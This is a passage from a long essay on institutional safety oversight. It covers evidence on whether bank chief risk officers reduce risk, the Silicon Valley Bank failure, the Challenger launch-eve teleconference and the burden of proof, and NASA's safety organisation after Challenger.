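*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) is much less encouraging. It tracked the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay. Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use newer, riskier kinds, including credit derivatives and swaps agreed privately between two parties, according to a University of Toronto summary. They were not more likely to use futures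 and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that risk managers came to see their job differently. In the calm 1990s, banks had less use for people who warned of disaster, and risk managers began to present themselves as a source of profit. They now aimed to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit earned for each unit of risk.

Suppose a bank is willing to risk losing $100 million and its traders are risking only $60 million. A cautious risk officer would keep the other $40 million as a margin for error, because the estimates may be wrong. An officer who wants the best risk-adjusted return would look for a derivative to use it up. Pernell described a shift from the first approach to the second in an American Sociological Association press release. She said risk officers had come to think that the margin for error "didn't serve shareholders"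 and used derivatives to bring risk up to the edge of the allowable limits.

The other explanation is moral licensing, people's tendency to feel freer to misbehave after doing something virtuous. When a bank appoints a CRO, managers in other departments may conclude that someone else is looking after risk and watch their own decisions less closely. Critics of the three lines model make a similar complaint.

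The data show a correlation between having a CRO and holding risky derivatives, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. A bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO first. Derivatives can also protect a bank against losses, so a large holding is not always dangerous. Another difficulty, which Pernell acknowledges, is that many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble. She suggests that Canadian risk officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and investors there kept them under better control. If so, the damage came from the officers' goals rather than from the post itself.

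### What happened when the law required a risk officer

In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main banking law after the crisis. The Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and a Federal Reserve rule under the Act required those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO. Many banks already complied. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the banks that did not to test the effect of the requirements.

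Their main method compares changes in risk, which avoids directly comparing cautious banks with reckless ones. They took the banks that had to create a risk committee or a CRO post, measured how much their risk changed afterward, and subtracted the change at large banks that already had one. Events that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis, should cancel out, so the result estimates the effect of the new committee or post.

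Risk fell in both groups after the law, and the new committees had no detectable effect on it. At the banks that had to appoint a CRO, share prices were more volatile than the comparison predicted, by about 23 per cent of the typical level. But only four banks had to appoint one, against 19 that already had a CRO, and the effect disappeared without the data from 2008 and 2009. Risk at the 19 had also risen more during the crisis and so had further to fall, which could by itself have made the four look worse.

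CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a later version of the study, which uses data up to 2018 and includes 120 different analyses. A mandated committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant change in the other 83 per cent.

This is the best available evidence on what happens when a regulator forces banks to create the post, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a good risk officer helps. The Federal Reserve wanted a CRO who had experience of evaluating a bank's risks and reported directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a given officer met either condition, so they recorded only whether an executive had "risk" in their title,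 which would count Alder and Birch as the same.

### Can all of these studies be right?

These findings can largely be reconciled, because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the risk function was, and by 2008 every bank in their sample had a CRO under their broad definition. Pernell and colleagues and Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a CRO at all. All three results would follow if a CRO title without power does nothing, and power combined with an attentive board does some good. Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial structures also predicts this pattern, since banks that create the post to satisfy a regulator should get less from it than banks that wanted one.

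The studies also used different measures of safety. A bank can hold more derivatives and still have smaller falls in its share price on its worst days, if someone competent is monitoring them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with bigger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions, which they took as a sign that banks with more exposure invest more in control. Pernell and colleagues found a similar association but interpreted it mostly as a sign that risk officers lead banks to hold more derivatives.

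Stulz and Tompkins, who combined bank data with interviews about the work of risk committees, also found that setting up a committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. They had not expected it to, because in their theory a committee makes sure that the bank has proper systems and policies, and a bank that trusts its controls may sensibly decide to take more risk. Banks are supposed to take risks, so a good risk function might mainly prevent unintended ones, which would hardly show up in average volatility.

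None of these studies assigned strong risk officers to banks at random. Banks choose their own risk officers, which can bias the results in either direction. A cautious bank may hire a strong officer and also make fewer bad loans, which would make the officer look more useful than they are. A bank planning to expand into riskier business may hire a strong officer for that reason, which would make the officer look harmful. Even the Dodd-Frank study relied on a law that selected banks by size, and the banks that had not already complied probably differed from those that had.

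Ellul and Yerramilli tested in two ways whether culture explained their result. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. They also estimated the strength of each bank's risk function from changes at other banks of similar size after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which should have little to do with that bank's own appetite for risk. The association held in both tests. But they found that banks with heavy losses in 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that culture explains part of the association, and they accept that they cannot fully separate its effect from that of the risk function.

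On balance, the evidence moderately supports combining a risk officer who has real standing with a board that pays attention, but there is almost no evidence that creating the post is enough. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) gives the example of JPMorgan, which had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012 when a flawed trading strategy in its London office cost it $6 billion.

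### Influence through tools

Statistics on pay and reporting lines cannot show how a risk manager changes somebody's mind. Hall, Mikes and Millo spent five years studying this at two banks based in Britain for *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015). They looked at how risk managers built personal connections with decision-makers, and at how they adopted, used and reworked tools such as reports and models, which Hall and colleagues call toolmaking.

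In a large company, specialists in areas such as finance, strategy and risk compete for a few executives' attention, each believing their information is important. Hall and colleagues argue that toolmaking is central to how experts compete, and that earlier research focused too much on formal structure and personal contacts.

Reworking a tool matters because the first version is rarely much use outside the risk department, as with the 76-page report that one of Ashby's interviewees inherited. If a risk manager asks lenders what they need to know and revises the report to suit them, it may become a single page that they consult before approving a loan. The risk department then influences the decision even if no rule requires its consent.

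Managers will ignore a risk model or treat it as a formality if only specialists understand it. But if the model is so simple that managers can run it alone, they may stop consulting the specialists who know when it gives misleading answers. A risk department therefore has to make tools that other people want to use while giving them a reason to keep consulting it. Departments also differ over what makes a good tool: some trust measurement, while others distrust the numbers and offer top managers scenarios and expert opinion.

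Two banks are too few to show how common this is. Risk officers can also be influential without making a bank safer. Those in Pernell's account gained influence by being useful to people who wanted more profit. A safety team that measures its success by how often other departments use its tools could drift in the same direction, so it should also count the times its tools led someone to scale back their plans.

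### The rules after 2008

Although researchers had not agreed on whether stronger risk officers make banks safer, in 2014 and 2015 regulators adopted three sets of rules or guidelines that covered most of the weaknesses in the HBOS, Lehman and Washington Mutual cases.

**The Federal Reserve's CRO requirement.** The Federal Reserve completed its chief risk officer rule, 12 CFR 252.33, in March 2014, and it took effect the following January. The officer must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms, and must report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. This double reporting line is a compromise that gives the officer a way around the chief executive without cutting the officer off from management. Aebi and colleagues treated the two lines as separate arrangements, so their results don't measure how well the combination works.

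The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its **heightened standards** guidelines in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The guidelines turn the three lines model into a supervisory standard. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive.

Under the Basel Committee's 2015 guidelines, dismissing a CRO should require approval from the board or its risk committee, and the bank should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. If such a rule had bound HBOS and had covered posts below the CRO, the bank would have had to explain Moore's departure to the FSA. The guidelines have no legal force until national regulators adopt them.

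The American rules now cover fewer banks. A law of May 2018 raised the threshold for a compulsory risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for a compulsory CRO from $50 billion to $100 billion. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would leave only the very largest banks subject to them. By contrast, the Basel Committee still recommends, in its 2026 guidelines, that the board control the appointment and dismissal of the CRO.

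Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, studied American banks from 2015 to early 2020 and found that the large banks that benefited from the 2018 law became riskier and posed more danger to the financial system. They also became more profitable, and their compliance costs fell. The law relaxed several kinds of supervision at once, so the study cannot show how much of the change, if any, came from the rules on risk committees and officers.

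### A required post left empty

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its deposits had grown rapidly while interest rates were low, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

Silicon Valley Bank had grown large enough for the Federal Reserve to require a CRO, but the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had been without one for much of 2022, while interest rates were climbing. According to the review, when the bank's models showed that it was exceeding its limits on interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. Questioning such changes is a central part of a CRO's job. Lehman had achieved much the same result by raising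 its limits.

A CRO might not have saved the bank. The bank had bought most of the bonds before the post fell vacant, and by 2022 selling them would have meant recording large losses. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had also noticed serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management, and the review criticised them for not forcing the bank to fix these quickly enough. A CRO that summer could have told the directors how bad things were, but the directors would still have had to act.

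James Lam, a former chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that Silicon Valley Bank had lacked a strong, independent chief risk officer (CRO). At E*Trade he had tried to secure that independence with a written rule that the chief executive needed the committee's approval to hire or dismiss the CRO or change the CRO's pay. Such a rule protects a sitting officer but doesn't address a vacancy, which can suit managers who would rather not hear objections. To keep its safety function working after a resignation, a company should name a deputy with the same powers in advance, set a deadline for finding a successor, and bar any change to risk limits or risk models in the meantime unless the independent directors approve it.

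## Deciding who must prove what: the night before the Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had one evening to press their warnings, while the risk officers at HBOS, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual had months or years. The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, and on 27 January 1986 they advised NASA not to launch in the next morning's cold. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

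The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains the fullest account of that evening. Former Secretary of State William Rogers led the commission, known as the Rogers Commission. The commission's witnesses disagreed about who had said what, but much less about the order of events.

### The joint and its rings

Each booster was a steel tube made of several segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Where two segments met, a tongue on the upper rim fitted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Thiokol's designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into place. Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the joint open, so the ring had to move fast enough to fill a widening gap. If it was too slow,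 hot gas would get past it, which engineers called blow-by, and the second ring would have to hold. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to do so in the next 160, and had only a slight chance after that. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's expert on the rings, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

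### The teleconference

NASA had called off a launch on the 27th because of high winds. Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight and between 26 and 29°F at launch time. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, met the company's engineers, who thought this was too cold. He then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald told him to bring in Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision.

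Two managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, understood Thiokol differently on a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood thought the company was recommending a delay, while his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised some questions that needed an answer. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, but Reinartz decided not to.

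The main call began at 8:45 with about 30 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, none of them from NASA's safety staff. The engineers relied mainly on flight 51-C of January 1985, when the rings had been at an estimated 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight. Hot gas had passed the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly argued that even colder rings would take longer to seal. When NASA's people asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more measurements of how rubber behaves in the cold. Someone then pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse.

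The test results were mixed. In early 1985 Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In flight it would have only a fraction of a second to seal the joint. But Thiokol had fired four motors on the ground at around 50°F without any blow-by.

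Lund ended the presentation by recommending that NASA not launch until the rings were at 53°F or above. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for a recommendation, and Kilminster supported the engineers. Mulloy then argued that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning on which NASA had been flying since 1982. George Hardy, the senior Marshall engineer on the call, said he was appalled by Thiokol's case but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Ebeling remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but he didn't believe they had gone over the phone line to Utah.

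Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's people stayed off the line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the head of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The managers took comfort from tests in which a ring had sealed despite a cut 0.125 inches deep, about three times the worst erosion on 51-C. Those tests showed that a ring could seal after losing some rubber, but the engineers were worried that a cold ring would not get into place in time. Lund hesitated, and Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to the launch.

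At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In an interview carried by The Public's Radio in 2026, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell said he still regretted not telling NASA that there was a dissenting view. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, told his boss that he agreed with Thiokol's engineers that it was too cold to launch, but his boss did not pass this on.

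McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They answered that it was not his concern. Soon after, they phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, but Lucas had no part in the launch decision.

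Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, and launch director Gene Thomas therefore approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against it. They also did not know that Mulloy had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle in 1985 because of ring damage and had then waived it for six flights in a row. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### From "is it safe?" to "can you prove it is unsafe?"

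Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that in all its earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. He did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly also testified that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review.

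Proof of that kind was impossible. The two boosters had six of these joints, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six seals had not failed even on Challenger. Anyone who claimed to have proved that the rings would fail at that temperature would have been wrong about those five.

Not everyone agrees that the burden of proof moved. Mulloy said he had only tested the logic of a contractor's advice, as he always did, and Hardy had promised not to overrule that advice. Russell said at one point that the call had felt much like an ordinary readiness review. But two people at Marshall expressed surprise at the time, before they had any reason to defend themselves. William Riehl, a materials engineer, wrote in his notes that he had never expected to see Marshall wanting to fly when Thiokol did not. Cecil Houston, Marshall's manager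 at Kennedy, told his Thiokol counterpart he was surprised because Marshall was usually more cautious than Thiokol.

The two sides may have disagreed about which claim was new and therefore needed support. NASA had accepted the joint's known faults and flown 24 times with no temperature limit on it, so to Mulloy the 53°F limit was the new claim, and whoever proposed it should support it. For the engineers, the new claim was that the shuttle could launch at 29°F, because none had flown with rings colder than 53°F. NASA had no written rule for deciding between these views, and Mulloy spoke for the customer.

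### The flights that nobody counted

Before Challenger, seven shuttle flights had come back with heat damage or blow-by in these joints. Their ring temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four of the seven flights were cool and three were warm, which looks like no pattern at all. The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared only these flights. It then added the flights without damage:

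| Ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

A list of damaged flights can show how damage was spread across temperatures, but not how likely it was at any of them, because that also depends on how many flights came back clean. Every flight that came back clean had been at 66°F or above, so leaving out the clean flights hid how often warm joints came through undamaged. (One of the 20 should not really count, because its boosters sank at sea and nobody could inspect them. That makes the share 3 in 19, or 16 per cent.)

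If temperature made no difference and damage had struck 7 of the 23 inspected flights at random, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the case, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the results. Someone with a list of flights and temperatures could have done the calculation by hand during the call.

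Cherry's teaching note *Challenger* (University of Waterloo, 1995) prints the chart of damaged flights beside the chart of all flights. The first is roughly U-shaped, because 51-C had three incidents of damage at the cold end and 61-A had two at the warm end. The whole argument against a temperature effect depended on 61-A, and Cherry wonders whether people would have drawn the right conclusion even from the chart of damaged flights alone if that flight had had only one incident.

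### How dangerous was the launch?

The note also reprints the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), in which the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. Even the lower figure is alarming, since it means this joint would destroy about one shuttle in every 50 such launches.

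*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Academies' 1988 review of shuttle safety, shows how such an estimate works. It divides the disaster into steps and offers the calculation only to illustrate a method.

1. The first ring erodes. A curve fitted to the earlier flights gives the probability *p* at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*. At 31°F, *p* is 0.95.
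2. Gas gets past the eroded ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases, so the running probability becomes 0.95 × 0.292 = 0.277.
3. The gas erodes the second ring. This had happened in 2 of 7 cases, which gives 0.277 × 0.286 = 0.079.
4. The second ring fails. It had never done so, and nobody had a figure. Call the probability *f*.

With six joints, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079*f*)⁶, where *f* is the chance that an eroded second ring fails. This is about 11 per cent if *f* is one in four, and 39 per cent if an eroded second ring always fails. At 60°F the curve gives an erosion probability of only 0.13, and with *f* at one in four the chance that at least one joint fails drops to about 1.6 per cent. These results are close to those of Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, as expected, since the data are much the same.

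The uncertainty is large. Ring temperatures on earlier flights had ranged from 53 to 81°F, a span of 28 degrees, and 31°F was 22 degrees below the coldest of them. With *f* at one in four, the National Academies gave a 90 per cent range of 1 to 12 per cent for the chance of disaster.

With a range that wide, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose NASA had been willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of losing the shuttle to these seals. If a manager had to show that the risk was below 5 per cent, he would have failed, because it might have been 12, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground. If an engineer had to show that it was above 5 per cent, he would also have failed, because it might have been 1, and the shuttle would have flown on the same evidence. The burden of proof would matter much less if more data narrowed the range until it fell on one side of the limit, but disputes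 just before a deadline tend to be about conditions that nobody has tested.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley thought the key question that night was what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe, and that any answer had to be a probability. Nothing in the Rogers Commission's account suggests that anyone on the call proposed a probability.

### Were the engineers' charts to blame?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but failed to stop the launch because they presented it badly. Their 13 charts omitted the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights, and no chart plotted damage against temperature. He wrote that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a proper scatterplot of the two.

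Robison, Boisjoly and two co-authors replied in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002), which makes three main points.

- The engineers did not have the temperatures of all the flights. They had tried to get them and failed, so they could not have drawn Tufte's chart.
- Tufte plotted a score for overall damage, in which erosion counted heavily. The engineers were worried about blow-by, since a ring that has not sealed lets hot gas through and burns away much faster. On 51-C the soot was black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints. On 61-A it was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. For the engineers, therefore, the warm flight did not cancel out the cold one.
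- Tufte's temperature axis mixed the temperature of the rings with that of the air. The two can differ a lot. On 51-C the air was at 64°F when the rings were at 53°F.

The reply convincingly defends the engineers against Tufte's charge of incompetence. He blamed them for leaving out numbers that they did not have, and one of the accused engineers was well placed to know that they did not have them. The reply is less convincing as a defence of how Thiokol and NASA had analysed the problem. Thiokol had worked out the ring temperature for 51-C, and the Commission had figures for every flight within months, so somebody could have assembled them during the year after 51-C. That work was the two organisations' responsibility, and a few engineers could hardly have been expected to do it on the afternoon before a launch.

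It is also doubtful that any chart would have been enough. Hardy and Mulloy already knew that the engineers saw a link with temperature. They wanted proof, and they could still have called the data inconclusive if a scatterplot showed nothing below 53°F. But a chart showing damage on every cool flight would have made that harder to argue, and Lund might have held out longer.

### Rival explanations

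The Rogers Commission blamed the decision largely on poor communication. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to contain problems instead of reporting them upwards, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also concluded that the top officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had passed the matter up to Reinartz and Lucas. When Rogers asked him separately why he had not told Aldrich, Mulloy said that the rings were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it.

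In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which does not require anyone to have hidden anything. She called it the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from design because earlier departures did no visible harm. The history of the rings fits this well. Their designers expected no hot gas to touch them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. Managers kept the shuttle flying, worked out how much erosion a ring could survive, and treated later damage within that limit as normal. According to the Rogers Commission's executive director, in some reviews they predicted erosion of up to 0.090 inches and called it acceptable because a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of about 5 per cent.

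By 1985 NASA expected erosion, so Mulloy no longer counted it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the ring problem in its tracking system, although the redesign was far from finished. When the Rogers Commission asked Russell why he had requested this, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

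Marshall's own history is more sympathetic to its managers. In its chapter *The Challenger Accident*, Dunar and Waring argue that the Commission oversimplified events because it dismissed what Marshall's people told it. In their account, the managers had studied the joint for years, sincerely believed it was safe, and told their superiors so, including at a detailed briefing in Washington in August 1985. They did not tell those superiors about the call because they thought they had settled the matter. Dunar and Waring conclude that people who did not think the joint was dangerous could not have prevented the accident.

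That conclusion goes too far. According to the same chapter, the link between temperature and damage was easy to quantify, and Marshall left the effect of cold on the rings out of the August briefing. Managers can sincerely believe something because they have not checked it. The chapter also adds causes that the Commission played down or missed. Thiokol could earn up to 14 per cent of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 per cent for safety. NASA had just invited other companies to compete for the booster work, which gave Thiokol's managers a reason to please Marshall that month. Houston thought rivalry between NASA's centres helped explain why Reinartz and Mulloy told their own director about the rings but not Aldrich, who worked for another centre.

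Vaughan's theory explains why the managers believed what they did, and the Commission's explains why nobody outside Marshall had a chance to question those beliefs. The two conflict mainly over whether a call to Aldrich would have saved Challenger. Thomas and Lucas both said that they would have objected if they had known more, but they said so after seven people had died. Reinartz doubted that a call would have mattered, since Thiokol and Marshall had by then agreed to launch. He was probably right if Aldrich would have heard only that the contractor had withdrawn a concern about a familiar problem. Aldrich might have reacted differently if he had heard that the contractor's engineers still objected and that nobody had tested the joint in such cold.

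### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

The commission learned of the engineers' objections from McDonald, not from NASA. At its first public hearing, on 6 February, Lovingood mentioned some concern about the cold and said that Thiokol had recommended launching. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy testified that everyone had concluded the temperature was not a problem. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* record that the commission's staff read his words back on 14 February, when the commission questioned the people who had been on the call.

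Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to talk publicly, but Boisjoly and Ebeling described the call to reporters from National Public Radio, who broadcast the details on 20 February without naming the two engineers. According to The Public's Radio, Thiokol demoted and sidelined McDonald. Members of Congress then warned that the company would never get another NASA contract if it punished him or the other engineers. Thiokol gave way and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, which he did successfully.

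Boisjoly said in 1987 that he had no regrets, because he had been talking to people who had the power to stop the launch. He became a well-known advocate of ethical decision-making in engineering and died in 2012.

McDonald kept his career because Congress threatened his employer's main source of income, and Congress did so only because a televised disaster had made him famous. Paul Moore at HBOS had no such protector. An engineer who stops a launch that would have gone wrong is in a weaker position than either of them, because there is no accident to show that the engineer was right.

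### How a written burden of proof would have worked

A short rule could have been enough for that night. It might have barred launching outside the conditions in which the equipment had already worked without damage, unless the manager who wanted to launch showed in writing that the risk was no higher. Missing data would have counted against launching.

Mulloy would then have had to show that the joint would seal at about 29°F. He had two tests at 30°F, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, established that these used a ring in a test device, not a real joint. The coldest firing of a complete motor that he knew of was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand in a way that was not possible on a shuttle. He could not have shown that the joint would seal, and Lund would not have had to prove anything.

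The wording would have needed care, because NASA's existing written limit did not work. It required the motor to operate between 40 and 90°F. Reinartz cited this range against Thiokol's demand for 53°F, even though the forecast was well below 40. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine. He said that so much fuel insulates itself, and hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. A limit should therefore specify which part might fail and where to measure its temperature.

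Thiokol's own limit was also too low. The engineers chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, but that was the flight with the alarming black grease. They had treated a near miss as the edge of the safe range, itself a small case of normalised deviance. If they had counted only undamaged flights, the limit would have been 66°F.

Mulloy feared that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April, but it would not have stopped any of the first 24 flights. Three of those took off in January or February and had ring damage, with the rings at exactly 53°F on 51-C and warmer on the other two. A 66°F limit would have delayed four of the 24, or one in six. Under either limit, Challenger would probably have waited longer than a few hours, since the air was still only 36°F when it took off two hours late. Thiokol's contract also included a $10 million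 penalty for a delay caused by the boosters.

By Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's estimates, waiting for 60°F would have reduced the chance of disaster by 11 percentage points. If NASA had faced the same choice nine times and waited each time, it could have expected to save one shuttle and its crew. That would justify nine delays, but this example makes the rule look better than it is, because everyone now knows that the objection was right. Most objections will be weaker, and a rule that lets anyone stop a launch by pointing to missing data would stop nearly every launch, since some data are always missing.

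The objector should therefore carry a burden of proof too, but a light one. They should have to name a way the equipment could fail and show that the planned conditions differ from those already tested in a way that matters to that failure. Boisjoly could do both on the evening of the 27th without estimating a probability. After that, the burden should pass to whoever wants to launch.

The rule also needs an official way to make exceptions, or managers will make unofficial ones. Mulloy both imposed the 1985 launch constraint and waived it, and his superiors never heard about it. Only someone above the manager responsible for the schedule should be able to waive the rule, and only after hearing the objection from the person who raised it. Under this arrangement, Aldrich or Moore could still have decided to launch at 29°F, but only after Boisjoly had shown them his photographs.

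## Giving engineers their own chain of authority: NASA since Challenger

Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative. In its chapter "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission said it had heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

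NASA's safety staff studied hazards, its reliability staff worked out how each part might fail and how serious the failure would be, and its quality staff inspected equipment and tracked problems. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented it. NASA has tried twice to build one, after Challenger and again after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

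### Why the safety staff were silent

Part of the explanation is whom they worked for. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Most of the safety offices at Kennedy answered to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of only 20, one of whom spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

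NASA had also been cutting safety jobs. It declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose. A separate panel on crew safety, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, ended when its chairman retired in 1981.

As a result, nobody counted how many flights had damage to the rings in the main booster joints. Inspectors found it on only one of the shuttle's first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half had it. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that his staff had the data and that the trend would have been obvious if anyone had compiled them.

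The count might also have shown that a supposed remedy was dangerous. Technicians checked the joints for leaks with pressurised gas, and they doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch at about the time the damage became common. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Yet in the summer of 1985 managers assured Jesse Moore, who headed spaceflight at headquarters, that higher pressure would reduce the damage. By then NASA had used it on four of the boosters' nozzle joints, and the rings in all four had eroded.

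Better reporting lines would not have prevented every mistake, because the safety staff made some of them. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston proposed ending the rule that offices such as Marshall's must report flight-safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

### The office NASA created in 1986

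The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office under an associate administrator, who would report directly to the head of NASA. The office would have its own staff, independence from the programmes and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up the office within weeks and placed it at the top level of the organisation.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second shuttle disaster, found in 2003 that the head of NASA's safety office had never had direct authority over the safety staff at the agency's centres. Those staff still depended on the centres and programmes for money. A shuttle manager could therefore decide how much safety analysis to pay for and, to a large extent, when to ask for it. Lehman's managers had similar power over their risk officer's limits.

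In early briefings, NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The Board concluded that this did not match reality, and found that the shuttle's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. The right to stop work is a good example of a ceremonial function because nobody used it.

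### The pictures nobody took

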